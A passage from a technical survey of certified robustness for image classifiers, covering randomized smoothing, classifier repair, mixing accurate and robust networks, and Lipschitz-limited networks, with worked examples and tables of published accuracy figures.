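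The approximating polynomial slightly violates the slope condition, so the programme has to allow a tiny average violation. The violation could still be large at particular inputs, so Lange and colleagues smooth the fitted polynomial with the same kind of noise, which spreads any large local violation over nearby inputs. After smoothing, extending each danger interval by $r$ at both ends makes the intervals valid for all inputs outside a set of probability at most $Kr/4$.

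The last step is to choose the threshold. If we draw it at random between 0 and 1, the probability of mislabelling an example is the distance between the label and the polynomial's value, clipped to between 0 and 1. The probability that the threshold falls in an input's danger interval is at most the interval's width. Clean error and boundary volume are therefore both low on average over thresholds, but perhaps not at any single threshold. Lange and colleagues find three thresholds for which the weighted averages of clean error and boundary volume are both low. They then cut the input space into at most 25 parallel strips and assign one threshold to each, so that each threshold gets the share of errors and danger intervals set by its weight.

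### How much control K gives

Raising $K$ admits more complicated classifiers, which can lower $\mathrm{opt}_K$ but never raise it. It also raises $Kr$. Suppose $r=0.02$ and $\mathrm{opt}_K$ has the invented values below. The last two columns give the bound on adversarial risk if the constant hidden in $O(Kr)$ is 1 or 3.

| $K$ | $\mathrm{opt}_K$ | $Kr$ | Bound, constant 1 | Bound, constant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
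| 1 | 20% | 2% | 22% | 26% |
| 3 | 10% | 6% | 16% | 28% |
| 6 | 7% | 12% | 19% | 43% |

The best choice is $K=3$ if the constant is 1, but $K=1$ if the constant is 3. So the user cannot choose $K$ well from the theorem alone, even knowing $\mathrm{opt}_K$, which is itself unknown before training. However, $K$ and $r$ do fix the boundary-volume part of the bound in advance, up to the constant.

The constant in the proof is large. The edges between strips can add up to $19r$ to the bound, widening the danger intervals up to $2r$, and the tolerated violations of the slope condition another $4r$. Together these terms come to 50% at $r=0.02$ and 100% at $r=0.04$, before adding any term that depends on $K$, so the bound can be informative only if $r$ is below about 0.04. But the running time for the bound on adversarial risk is about $d^{1/r^2}$, again ignoring constants and logarithms in the exponent.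 With ten inputs and $r=0.02$, that is $10^{2500}$ steps. A better analysis might reduce the constant, but known lower bounds for a broad family of algorithms suggest that the running time cannot fall much, even for a learner that ignores robustness.

A user who could run the algorithm would not have to rely on the constant. They could measure the share of new inputs that have the threshold in their widened danger interval or lie within $r$ of an edge between strips. Adding $Kr/4$ and an allowance for sampling error to this share would give a numerical bound on boundary volume. This would be certified control, and the bound might be far below the one in the proof.

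The assumption about the inputs is harder to remove, since pixel values in photographs are neither independent nor normally distributed. Lange and colleagues extend the theorem to strongly log-concave distributions, which are at least as concentrated as some normal distribution, but the extension depends on a result that other mathematicians have announced but not yet published. Some assumption is necessary because, if the data lie on exponentially many points that are all far apart, every labelling of them is robust, and a learner can find out a point's label only by seeing that point.

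Simple classes may allow an easier route. Lange and colleagues cite a 2026 algorithm by Tikhonov and Vasilyan that learns combinations of $m$ halfspaces from normally distributed inputs. It always outputs a classifier of that form, so when $m=1$ the classifier's boundary volume is at most about $0.8r$. However, its accuracy is guaranteed only relative to the best classifier of that form, whose clean error may be higher than $\mathrm{opt}_K$.

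### Repairing a classifier that already exists

A common way to make an existing accurate classifier robust is to take a majority vote over its predictions on randomly noisy copies of the input, but this can greatly reduce accuracy. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2019) gives an example with two discs of radius 1 in the plane, centred 4 apart, one for each class. The original classifier predicts "negative" on the left disc and "positive" everywhere else, so it makes no errors. With a noise level of 1.5, most noisy copies of any input fall outside the left disc, so the vote is always "positive" and half the inputs get the wrong label.

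Głuch and Urbanke instead take a majority vote over real data. They divide the space into random cells and give each cell the label that the original classifier predicts for most of the data in it. An attacker can change a prediction only for inputs within $r$ of a cell's edge. If the cells are narrower than the gap between the classes, each cell contains only one class. Its label is wrong only if the original classifier mislabelled at least half the data there, so clean error at most doubles.

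The user sets a number $\alpha$ (unrelated to the margin exponent) that limits the share of inputs near an edge. To achieve a share of order $\alpha$, the cells need a diameter of $dr/\alpha$. Let $S(t)$ be the smallest share of the data that one would have to remove to leave the classes at least $t$ apart. Averaged over the random cells, the new classifier $g$ satisfies

$$A_r(g)\le 2S\!\left(\frac{dr}{\alpha}\right)+2C(f)+O(\alpha),$$

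where $f$ is the original classifier. A smaller $\alpha$ puts fewer inputs near an edge but requires wider cells, which are more likely to mix the classes. The bound makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and the user can estimate $C(f)$ before the repair. $S$ is harder to estimate, because it concerns the full distribution.

The bound is not useful for images because they have too many dimensions. On CIFAR-10, with 3,072 pixel values, $r=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the cells would need a diameter of about 15,000, ignoring constants. No two images can be more than about 55 apart, so every image could end up in one cell. If the data lie on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions, the surface's dimension replaces $d$. With the estimate of 35 dimensions for CIFAR-10, the diameter would still be 175.

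Some of this loss is unavoidable. Głuch and Urbanke consider two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3, one for each class. A perfect classifier would withstand any attack of radius below 0.15. But if a classifier mislabels even a small share of a high-dimensional sphere, most of the sphere lies close to some mislabelled point. For any classifier that makes some errors, adversarial risk stays at a fixed multiple of clean error only if the attack radius shrinks in proportion to $1/d$.

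The method also needs enough unlabelled data to hold a vote in every cell that matters, and the number of cells can grow exponentially with the dimension. Sampling artificial points inside each cell would remove the need for this data, but the guarantee would then depend on the classifier behaving similarly on artificial and real inputs.

In *Testable Sanitization via Boundary Geometry*, Zampetakis, Mamali and colleagues (2026) study what a buyer can do with a classifier from an untrusted supplier. Their example is a bank that buys a classifier for loan applications and worries that an applicant could get a loan by slightly altering a form. They show that it is hard to test whether the boundary volume is small, which would be the obvious precaution.

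In testable sanitization, the algorithm can query the classifier at any input and draw samples from the data. It must then either reject the classifier or output a repaired version that has small boundary volume and mostly agrees with the original. It may reject only if the original breaks the supplier's promise of small boundary volume, and even then it can output a repaired version instead if the repair succeeds.

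Unlike the algorithm with boundary ratio $K$, this method works for every data distribution. But according to Lange and colleagues, the repaired classifier is robust only at a radius about $\sqrt d$ times smaller than the promised one, and no method can avoid this loss, up to logarithmic factors, without assumptions about the data. For inputs with $d = 3{,}072$ values, a promised radius of 0.5 shrinks to a guaranteed radius of about 0.009. Under the general result, the repaired classifier may also disagree with the original on a share of inputs that depends on the boundary-volume bound. Closer agreement requires a more regular boundary and a limit on the radius.

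## Certificates from random noise: the noise level and the mixing weight

The learning algorithms in the previous section need either very few input variables or an infeasible number of steps. Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, including a large neural network, but the user finds out the bound only after training. The method adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the majority label. The user sets the noise level $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel value.

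### From votes to a radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the largest radius that such a vote can guarantee. Let $f$ be the base classifier, which labels the noisy copies, and $g$ the smoothed classifier, which returns the winner. At an input $x$, let $p_A$ be the probability that $f$ gives a noisy copy the winning label and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Then $g(x+\delta)=g(x)$ for every change $\delta$ with Euclidean length below

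$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal number is below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse.

The proof looks for the worst possible base classifier. Changing $x$ by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. Points further along in that direction become more likely, and points further back become less likely. So among all base classifiers that give label A a share $p_A$ of the original cloud, the one that loses the most votes assigns A to the points furthest back. Its boundary is flat, perpendicular to $\delta$, and lies $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ ahead of $x$. After the move, the cloud's centre is $\|\delta\|$ closer to the boundary, and A's share is

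$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\Big).$$

By the same argument, the runner-up's share is at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+\|\delta\|/\sigma)$. Label A stays ahead until the two are equal, which happens at $\|\delta\|=R$.

Suppose $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28, the radius is 0.64 at $\sigma=0.5$ and 0.32 at $\sigma=0.25$. Doubling the noise doubles the radius only if $p_A$ stays at 0.9, and normally it doesn't. For a linear classifier and an input 0.32 from its boundary, 90% of noisy copies stay on the right side at $\sigma=0.25$, but only 74% do at $\sigma=0.5$, and the formula gives a radius of 0.32 both times. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing never changes a two-label linear classifier's predictions and that the certificate equals the true distance to the boundary. For a neural network, more noise enlarges the radius only if $p_A$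 falls slowly enough.

No method can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone, but a particular network may be robust well beyond its certified radius. For example, suppose $f$ predicts "negative" on an interval around zero that contains just under half of the noisy copies of the input 0, and "positive" everywhere else. The vote is "positive" at every input, so no attack can change it, yet the certified radius at 0 is almost zero.

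The guarantee is also specific to the Euclidean norm. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Changing every value by one 8-bit step, much as in the panda example, produces a total change of about 1.5 in Euclidean length, so a certificate with a radius of 0.5 does not cover it.

### How the number of samples limits the radius

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

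1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a number $\underline p$ that is below the candidate's true probability with confidence $1-\beta$. They use $\beta=0.001$.
4. If $\underline p$ is above one half, certify the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\underline p)$. Otherwise abstain.

Even if all $n$ copies get the same label, the true probability could be slightly below 1, and the best lower limit on it is $\beta^{1/n}$. The certified radius is therefore at most $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\beta^{1/n})$. With $\beta=0.001$, this maximum is $3.2\sigma$ for 10,000 copies, $3.8\sigma$ for 100,000 and $4.3\sigma$ for a million. Each tenfold increase in copies adds less, so in practice the maximum is about $4\sigma$. Certifying a radius of 2 requires a noise level of at least about 0.5, however good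 the classifier is.

Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on 2019 hardware. Prediction without a certificate needs far fewer noisy copies, and took 0.15 seconds with 100 of them. The program abstains when the vote is too close to call, which happened for 12% of ImageNet photographs with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this, because the certificate guarantees only that the right label keeps its lead within the radius, and that lead may become so small that a finite vote often ends in an abstention.

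### From certified images to adversarial risk

To bound adversarial risk, we run the procedure on $m$ new test inputs. Let $q$ be the share that it mislabels, abstains on or fails to certify at radius $r$. An input that really is vulnerable or mislabelled passes with probability at most $\beta$, so the expected value of $q$ is at least $(1-\beta)A_r(g)$. Adding Hoeffding's allowance for sampling error gives, with probability at least $1-\rho$,

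$$A_r(g)\;\le\;q+\beta+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\rho)}{2m}}.$$

At $\sigma=0.25$, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of a sample of 500 ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5. If the sample was random, adversarial risk is at most $51+0.1+6.8=57.9\%$, with 99% confidence. A user who tried three noise levels and kept the best would have to raise the 6.8 points to 7.6, by the rule for tuned parameters explained earlier.

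Cohen and colleagues' own correction is only about one percentage point for 500 photographs. It accounts for random error from sampling the noise but not from choosing the photographs, so it bounds the risk on the test set but not on new inputs.

### Accuracy at each noise level

The first three rows below are from Cohen and colleagues. The last two are more recent ImageNet figures from *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025). They are for denoised smoothing, which uses a diffusion model (a network trained to clean up noisy images) to remove most of the noise from each copy before classifying it.

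| Method | $\sigma$ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 | Certified at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cohen and colleagues | 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0 |
| Cohen and colleagues | 1.0 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% |
| Denoised smoothing | 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0 |
| Denoised smoothing | 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |

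The zeros come from the sampling cap. With 100,000 copies, $\sigma=0.25$ cannot certify a radius above 0.95.

This is certified control, because each noise level comes with a valid bound on adversarial risk after training. But raising the noise lowers that bound only up to a point. On CIFAR-10, the share of images that Cohen and colleagues certified at a radius of 0.5 was 0% at $\sigma=0.12$, 42% at 0.25, 43% at 0.5 and 34% at 1.0. Clean accuracy at the same noise levels was 83%, 77%, 66% and 47%. Raising $\sigma$ from 0.25 to 1.0 therefore reduced both clean accuracy and certified robustness at that radius.

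The noise used in training behaves similarly. Cohen and colleagues kept the voting noise at 0.5 and trained base classifiers with other amounts. Certified accuracy was lower when the training noise was weaker or stronger than the voting noise, and weaker noise seemed to be worse.

A better base classifier improves the whole trade-off at a fixed noise level. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained on adversarial examples that attack the classifier's average output over noisy copies of the input, with noise then added to those examples. Their best ImageNet classifiers had a certified accuracy of 56% at radius 0.5 and 28% at radius 2, compared with 49% and 19% for Cohen and colleagues. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier gave noticeably worse certificates, since it doesn't prepare the network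 for noise. Adversarial training guarantees nothing by itself, but the smoothing certificate is valid for any training method.

Denoised smoothing made a larger difference. At $\sigma=0.5$, its clean accuracy is 17 points higher than the 2019 classifier's and its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 18 points higher, so $\sigma$ alone does not determine accuracy or risk.

### Why noise costs accuracy

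The noise is far larger than the attacks it protects against. On CIFAR-10, noise with $\sigma=0.25$ has a typical Euclidean length of about 14, while the largest radius it can certify is below 1. Clean training images contain nothing like these noisy copies, so developers train the base classifier on noisy images.

Training on noise can also limit what a model can learn. In *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) prove that above a critical noise level, which depends on the training data, a model trained on noisy copies of that data can no longer produce every labelling of the training set that it could produce without noise.

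In a small example, three training points lie on a line, one unit apart, and are labeled negative, positive and negative. A learner trained on unlimited noisy copies of each point minimizes its errors on them. Once $\sigma$ exceeds about 0.85, copies of the two negative points outnumber copies of the positive one everywhere, even at the positive point itself, so the learner labels the whole line negative. When $\sigma$ is between about 0.66 and 0.85, the positive region still exists but contains fewer than half of the positive point's noisy copies, so the vote labels that point negative.

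Gao and colleagues add that a smaller set of possible classifiers also makes it easier to learn from limited data, so training accuracy becomes a better guide to test accuracy. In their experiments, more noise narrowed the gap between the two, but accuracy fell considerably, with and without attacks. They also found that training on noise gives some robustness to attacks even without a vote, but that a vote is not effective without such training.

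Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, attribute the loss to using the same noise everywhere. Such noise tends to enlarge regions with a constant prediction, whether or not this fits the data. In the extreme case, the whole space gets one label, as in the two-disc example of Głuch and Urbanke. For a linear classifier, the noise has no effect because there is nothing to enlarge.

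### One noisy draw instead of a vote

A classifier can also add noise once and return whatever label the base classifier gives that single copy. Its answers are then random, and we can define its clean error and adversarial risk as average error probabilities. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, prove that for a Euclidean attacker,

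$$A_r-C\;\le\;2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{2\sigma}\right)-1.$$

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between two noise distributions whose centres are $r$ apart, which is the most that any event's probability can differ between them. A wrong label is one such event, so the attacker cannot raise its probability by more than this amount.

At $r=0.5$, the gap is at most 68 percentage points for $\sigma=0.25$, 38 points for $\sigma=0.5$ and 20 points for $\sigma=1$. These bounds hold for every base classifier and data distribution, and unlike the guarantees of the previous section, they contain no unknown constant. The user can therefore limit the gap before training by choosing $\sigma$, but still has to measure clean error.

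The bound limits the extra damage an attacker can do to such classifiers, but it allows clean error to rise with the noise. With unlimited noise, the answer no longer depends on the input. In the striped example, adversarial risk is still at least one half. Pinot and colleagues therefore conclude too much when they argue that accuracy and robustness do not conflict for these classifiers because the extra damage is limited.

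A majority vote has no comparable bound. Suppose that at every input, 60% of noisy copies get the right label at $\sigma=0.5$. The vote makes no clean errors because the mislabeled copies are always outvoted, but its certified radius is only 0.13, and an attacker with radius 0.5 might defeat it on every input. The single-draw classifier errs whenever it draws a mislabeled copy, so its clean error is 40%, but its adversarial risk against the same attacker is at most 78%.

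On CIFAR-10, Pinot and colleagues report clean accuracy above 82% and guaranteed accuracy of 45% against attacks of Euclidean length 0.5. The guarantee assumes that the attacker cannot foresee the noise. It also applies to each attempt separately, so an attacker who can submit the same altered image repeatedly will probably get a wrong answer before long.

### Noise levels that vary with the input

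The best noise level differs from image to image. In an illustration by Sun and colleagues, one input has a certified radius of 1.6 at $\sigma=0.5$ and no certificate at 0.25 or 1.0, while another has a radius of 0.3 or 0.4 at all three levels. But choosing $\sigma$ separately for each input invalidates the proof, because the attacker's altered input might get a different noise level and therefore a different vote.

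Sun and colleagues prove that the certificate survives if the noise level is constant near the input. If $\sigma(x)$ does not change within a distance $R_\sigma$ of $x$, and the usual formula gives a radius $R_c$ at that noise level, the prediction is constant within the smaller of the two. To establish $R_\sigma$, they smooth twice:

1. A first network, the estimator, looks at noisy copies of the input and votes on a noise level, such as 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0. The ordinary certificate for this vote gives $R_\sigma$.
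2. A second network classifies new copies with the chosen noise, which gives $R_c$.

Each stage may fail with probability 0.0005, so the probability that at least one fails is at most 0.001, even if the failures are related. Certification took 22.6 seconds per image, compared with 14.1 seconds for one fixed noise level.

Some earlier methods stored regions around the test inputs they had already seen, so a result could depend on the order of the inputs. Another allowed the noise level to vary only very slightly. Multiscale always uses the largest noise level that certifies an input, which is often not the best one.

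Sun and colleagues report that their method certifies 15.6% more CIFAR-10 images than Multiscale at radius 0.5, as a relative gain. Their results for fixed noise levels give a less favourable comparison:

| CIFAR-10 classifier | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 0.75 | Certified at 1.25 | Certified at 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed $\sigma=0.25$ | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0 | 0 |
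| Fixed $\sigma=0.5$ | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0 |
| Fixed $\sigma=1.0$ | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 7.3% |
| Multiscale | 76.5% | 39.2% | 28.5% | 16.0% | 7.9% |
| Sun and colleagues | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 8.8% |

A fixed noise level of 0.5 beats the new method in every column but the last, even though Sun and colleagues fine-tuned their classifier and used existing fixed-noise classifiers unchanged. On ImageNet, the same fixed level is slightly to clearly better at every radius they list up to 1.5. Varying the noise is useful for getting some protection at both small and large radii from one classifier, but when the attack radius is known, a single noise level chosen for it would usually work better.

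### Certificates that hold on average

Thousands of network evaluations per input are too many for most services. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) proposed replacing the certificate for each input with a test that takes less computation but may sometimes be wrong. The test approves or rejects each prediction, and the user limits how often it approves one that an attack has changed. With a limit of 5%, these false approvals occur on at most 5% of future inputs on average, whatever changes the attacker makes within the radius.

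A simple version of the test approves a prediction when the network's top score exceeds a threshold. The user sets the threshold with a calibration set, which is a sample of unlabelled inputs from the same source as future inputs. The main version of the method computes the full smoothing certificate only for these inputs. Conformal risk control, a general method for tuning a threshold with a statistical guarantee, then finds the lowest threshold that keeps the estimated rate of false approvals small enough.

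The calibration inputs are unattacked, so the target has to leave room for what an attacker could add. In the version that uses one noisy copy per calibration input, the smoothing formula determines how much. For a limit of 5%, a radius of 0.14 and $\sigma=0.5$, the target is

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.05)-0.14/0.5\big)\approx 2.7\%.$$

At these settings on ImageNet, ordinary smoothing certified 70% of inputs, using 2,000 network evaluations for each. The quick test passed 56% with 51 evaluations each, 50 of them to choose the label. Running the full certificate on inputs that fail the quick test raises the share to 72%, with an average of 829 evaluations per input.

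The user sets the limit in advance, but it covers only predictions that the attack changes. A prediction that was already wrong before the attack can still pass the test, so the share of inputs with an approved wrong label is at most the clean error plus 5%. A test that rejects every prediction also meets the limit, so the approval rate matters as much as the guarantee.

The guarantee limits only the average rate of false approvals. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that it does not apply to any particular input, class or subgroup, and that an unlucky calibration set can push the rate above the limit. Nearly all of the false approvals could fall on one rare class. The unaltered inputs must also come from the same source as the calibration set, so the guarantee does not cover an attacker who can choose which images to submit and picks the easy targets. Against such an attacker, the slower certificate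 for each input is much safer.

### Mixing an accurate and a robust classifier

Noise and training choices are not the only way to move along the trade-off. Bai and colleagues combine two finished networks, an accurate one and a robust one. If they give label $i$ the probabilities $a_i(x)$ and $h_i(x)$, the mixture gives it

$$(1-\alpha)\,a_i(x)+\alpha\,h_i(x).$$

The mixing weight $\alpha$ runs from 0, which leaves only the accurate network, to 1, which leaves only the robust one. The user can change it at any time without retraining either network.

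The mixture gains accuracy when the robust network has low confidence. Suppose that, for a clean photograph of a cat, the robust network assigns probabilities of 0.40 to "dog" and 0.35 to "cat", while the accurate one assigns 0.01 and 0.98. At $\alpha=0.6$, the mixture assigns 0.24 to "dog" and 0.60 to "cat", which corrects the robust network's mistake.

An attack may make the accurate network completely wrong, but that network can shift the comparison between two labels by at most $1-\alpha$. The mixture therefore keeps the robust network's top label if that label leads every other by at least $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ in the robust network throughout the attack radius. The required lead is 0.67 at $\alpha=0.6$ and 0.11 at $\alpha=0.9$. At $\alpha=0.5$ it is 1, and for smaller $\alpha$ no lead is enough. The guarantee depends on mixing probabilities, because raw scores have no upper limit and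 the accurate network's errors could outweigh any lead.

To turn this into a radius, we need to know how quickly the lead can shrink. Suppose the robust network's lead at $x$ is $m$, and each of its probabilities changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The lead shrinks by at most $2L$ per unit, so the mixture's prediction is safe within

$$\frac{m+1-1/\alpha}{2L}.$$

With $m=0.9$ and $L=1$, the certified radius falls from 0.45 at $\alpha=1$ to 0.28 at $\alpha=0.75$, 0.12 at $\alpha=0.6$ and zero at about $\alpha=0.53$. A smoothed classifier is a suitable robust network because the noise level limits $L$.

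For a given pair of networks, raising $\alpha$ always enlarges this radius, so the mixing weight, unlike the noise level, controls the certified radius in a consistent direction. However, this argument can never certify an input that the robust network alone would not, and the only benefit of mixing is in clean accuracy.

The mixture gains more when the robust network has high confidence in its correct predictions and low confidence in its wrong ones. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Bai and colleagues measured an average lead of 0.77 on attacked images that it classified correctly and 0.43 on clean images that it got wrong. The median lead on the correctly classified attacked images was 0.93, for which a weight of 0.52 is enough. As $\alpha$ passed one half, the mixture's accuracy under attack quickly rose from almost zero to more than 30%, about two thirds of the robust network's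 accuracy. These leads come from attacks, so they are estimates and do not certify robustness.

Bai and colleagues then use a third network to set $\alpha$ for each input. They prove that some choice of weights makes the mixture correct whenever either of the two mixed networks is correct, provided that no attacked input could have come from two classes. But the weights in the proof depend on the correct label, so the proof gives no way to find them when the label is unknown.

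On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the trained version reached 85.21% clean accuracy and 38.72% accuracy under AutoAttack at a maximum-norm radius of 8/255. Compared with its robust network alone, its clean accuracy was ten points higher and its accuracy under attack four points lower. This was a very good trade-off at the time, but the 38.72% is not certified. An attacker can now try to lower $\alpha$ as well as fool the two networks, and the certified radius above applies only if $\alpha$ is kept from falling too far. Bai and colleagues suggest enforcing a minimum $\alpha$ for users who want a guarantee.

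In a test with other CIFAR-100 networks, the mixture's measured robustness depended heavily on the attack. When Bai and colleagues trained the weight-choosing network against a PGD attack that had no access to it, the mixture kept 40.0% accuracy under that attack but only 23.5% under AutoAttack. Training against components of AutoAttack raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 32.9%, still four points below the robust network alone.

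## Certificates from Lipschitz limits and interval bounds

Lipschitz limits and interval bounds cap how far a network's scores can move within the attack radius. This avoids the repeated sampling of randomised smoothing and its small chance of error. A Lipschitz certificate takes one ordinary evaluation of the network, and an interval bound takes about two. But the caps are useful only if developers train the network to keep them tight, which lowers clean accuracy.

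### Dividing the lead by the slope

Suppose a network gives every label a score and predicts the label with the highest one, which leads the runner-up by $m$. If each score is $L$-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm (it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance), a change of length $t$ lowers the top score by at most $Lt$ and raises any other score by at most $Lt$. The lead shrinks by at most $2Lt$, so the label stays the same whenever

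$$t<\frac{m}{2L}.$$

Many networks meet a stricter condition, in which the whole list of scores, treated as one vector, moves by at most $Lt$. The top score then cannot fall by $Lt$ while another rises by $Lt$, because the vector would have moved by $\sqrt2\,Lt$. The lead shrinks by at most $\sqrt2\,Lt$, when the top score falls by $Lt/\sqrt2$ and another rises by the same amount. The certified radius is therefore $m/(\sqrt2L)$, about 41% larger than $m/(2L)$. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding factor for other norms.

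For example, suppose $L=1$ and the two highest scores are 1.3 for "cat" and 0.9 for "dog". The lead is 0.4, so the certified radius is 0.2 if each score is 1-Lipschitz and 0.283 if the whole score vector is. Researchers usually test these networks at Euclidean radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. A certified radius of 0.283 is just large enough for this prediction to pass at 72/255, but not at 108/255.

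We bound adversarial risk at radius $r$ by counting the new test inputs on which the correct label's score does not lead by more than $\sqrt2Lr$, then adding the usual allowance for sampling error. The noise certificates of the previous section follow from a similar argument, since Brau and colleagues show that smoothing limits the slope of a transformed vote share to $1/\sigma$.

### Building a network with a known constant

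Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers gives an upper limit on the constant of the whole network. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix has a constant equal to the matrix's largest singular value, which is the most it can stretch any vector. ReLU units have a constant of 1. The product can be far higher than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 4, and the certified radius is a quarter of what the true constant would give.

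Orthogonal matrices avoid this waste because they preserve the length of every vector. A training penalty can make a network's matrices only approximately orthogonal. Other methods enforce a limit of 1 by construction, either with a formula that converts any matrix into a suitable one or with an optimiser that moves only among orthogonal matrices.

A large lead for the correct label is not evidence of robustness without a known limit on how quickly that lead can shrink as the input changes. Brau and colleagues illustrate this on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network scored the correct label 10.2 above the next one, but the lead vanished within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image.

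The certificate divides by $L$, so underestimating $L$ makes the radius too large. Power iteration, a common way to compute the largest singular value, approaches it from below and can cause this error if it stops early. Brau and colleagues also describe how Tobler, Syeda and Murray formally checked the code for one well-known method and found that it implemented a correct theorem incorrectly. The flaws let a model pass as certified on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on more images than that figure allows.

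### Why a limit of 1 does not bound the risk

Setting $L=1$ in advance does not limit adversarial risk. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss* that dividing an ordinary network's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz. This changes none of its predictions, so clean error and adversarial risk stay the same. The top score's lead over the runner-up shrinks by the same factor as the Lipschitz constant, so the certified radii also stay the same.

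The striped example shows that a 1-Lipschitz classifier can have the highest possible adversarial risk. Let the score be the distance to the nearest edge between stripes, positive in positive stripes and negative in negative ones. This score is 1-Lipschitz, but its sign gives the Bayes classifier, whose adversarial risk is 1.

Béthune and colleagues also trained small 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, and the networks fitted more than 99% of those labels. The network trained with cross-entropy had correct predictions certified at radius 36/255 on 38% of the training images, compared with 91% for the network trained with a loss that rewards larger margins. On new images, both networks had 1% accuracy, which is chance, and zero certified accuracy. So neither the Lipschitz limit nor good certificates on the training set bound the risk on new inputs.

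### The loss temperature

If $L$ is fixed, the size of the leads depends on the training loss. With two labels and a score $g$, the cross-entropy with temperature $\tau$ is

$$\ln\big(1+e^{-\tau\,Y g(X)}\big).$$

Suppose the score is 0.1 on the correct side of zero. The loss is 0.64 at $\tau=1$ and almost zero at $\tau=100$. If the score is 0.1 on the wrong side, the loss is 0.74 at $\tau=1$ and about 10 at $\tau=100$. At the high temperature, training concentrates on inputs that are still wrong and ignores those that are barely right. At the low temperature, raising the score of a correct input is worth almost as much as fixing a mistake, so training enlarges the leads and tolerates some errors. (Some authors divide by the temperature instead, which reverses "high" and "low".)

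The loss depends only on the product of $\tau$ and the score, so a network with $L=8$ trained at $\tau=1$ is equivalent to one with $L=1$ trained at $\tau=8$. The Lipschitz limit $L$ can serve as the tuning parameter if the temperature $\tau$ stays fixed, but a value of $L$ means little without the value of $\tau$.

Béthune and colleagues trained the same small 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-10 at six temperatures, without data augmentation:

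| $\tau$ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Under PGD at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62.8% | 30.8% | 10.0% | 2.0% | 38.8% |
| 4 | 62.1% | 42.9% | 25.5% | 13.1% | 44.3% |
| 2 | 56.8% | 44.6% | 33.0% | 23.1% | 45.7% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 43.3% | 36.2% | 29.3% | 40.4% |
| 0.5 | 45.0% | 39.8% | 34.8% | 30.4% | 36.9% |
| 0.25 | 40.6% | 37.0% | 33.5% | 29.7% | 35.1% |

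Lowering the temperature reduces clean accuracy at every step. Certified accuracy rises and then falls, peaking at $\tau=2$ for the smallest radius, 1 for the middle one and 0.5 for the largest. Lowering the temperature below 0.5 worsens every measure in the table.

The last two columns suggest that much of the certified gain comes from better certificates rather than better robustness. As $\tau$ drops from 8 to 0.25, certified accuracy at 108/255 rises by almost 28 points, while accuracy under attack falls by nearly 4. True robust accuracy lies between these two figures, which are 2.0% and 38.8% at $\tau=8$ and 29.7% and 35.1% at $\tau=0.25$, so it may have fallen.

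A margin parameter works similarly. The hinge loss $\max(0,\,m_0-Yg(X))$ stops rewarding increases in a correct input's score once it reaches $m_0$. Developers of networks with many labels often set the target lead to $\sqrt2Lr$, the lead that a certificate at radius $r$ requires. The limit $L$ therefore fixes the required lead before training, and the temperature or margin controls how strongly training pushes scores toward it. Developers must count the share of new inputs that reach this lead after training.

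### The best Lipschitz-limited networks

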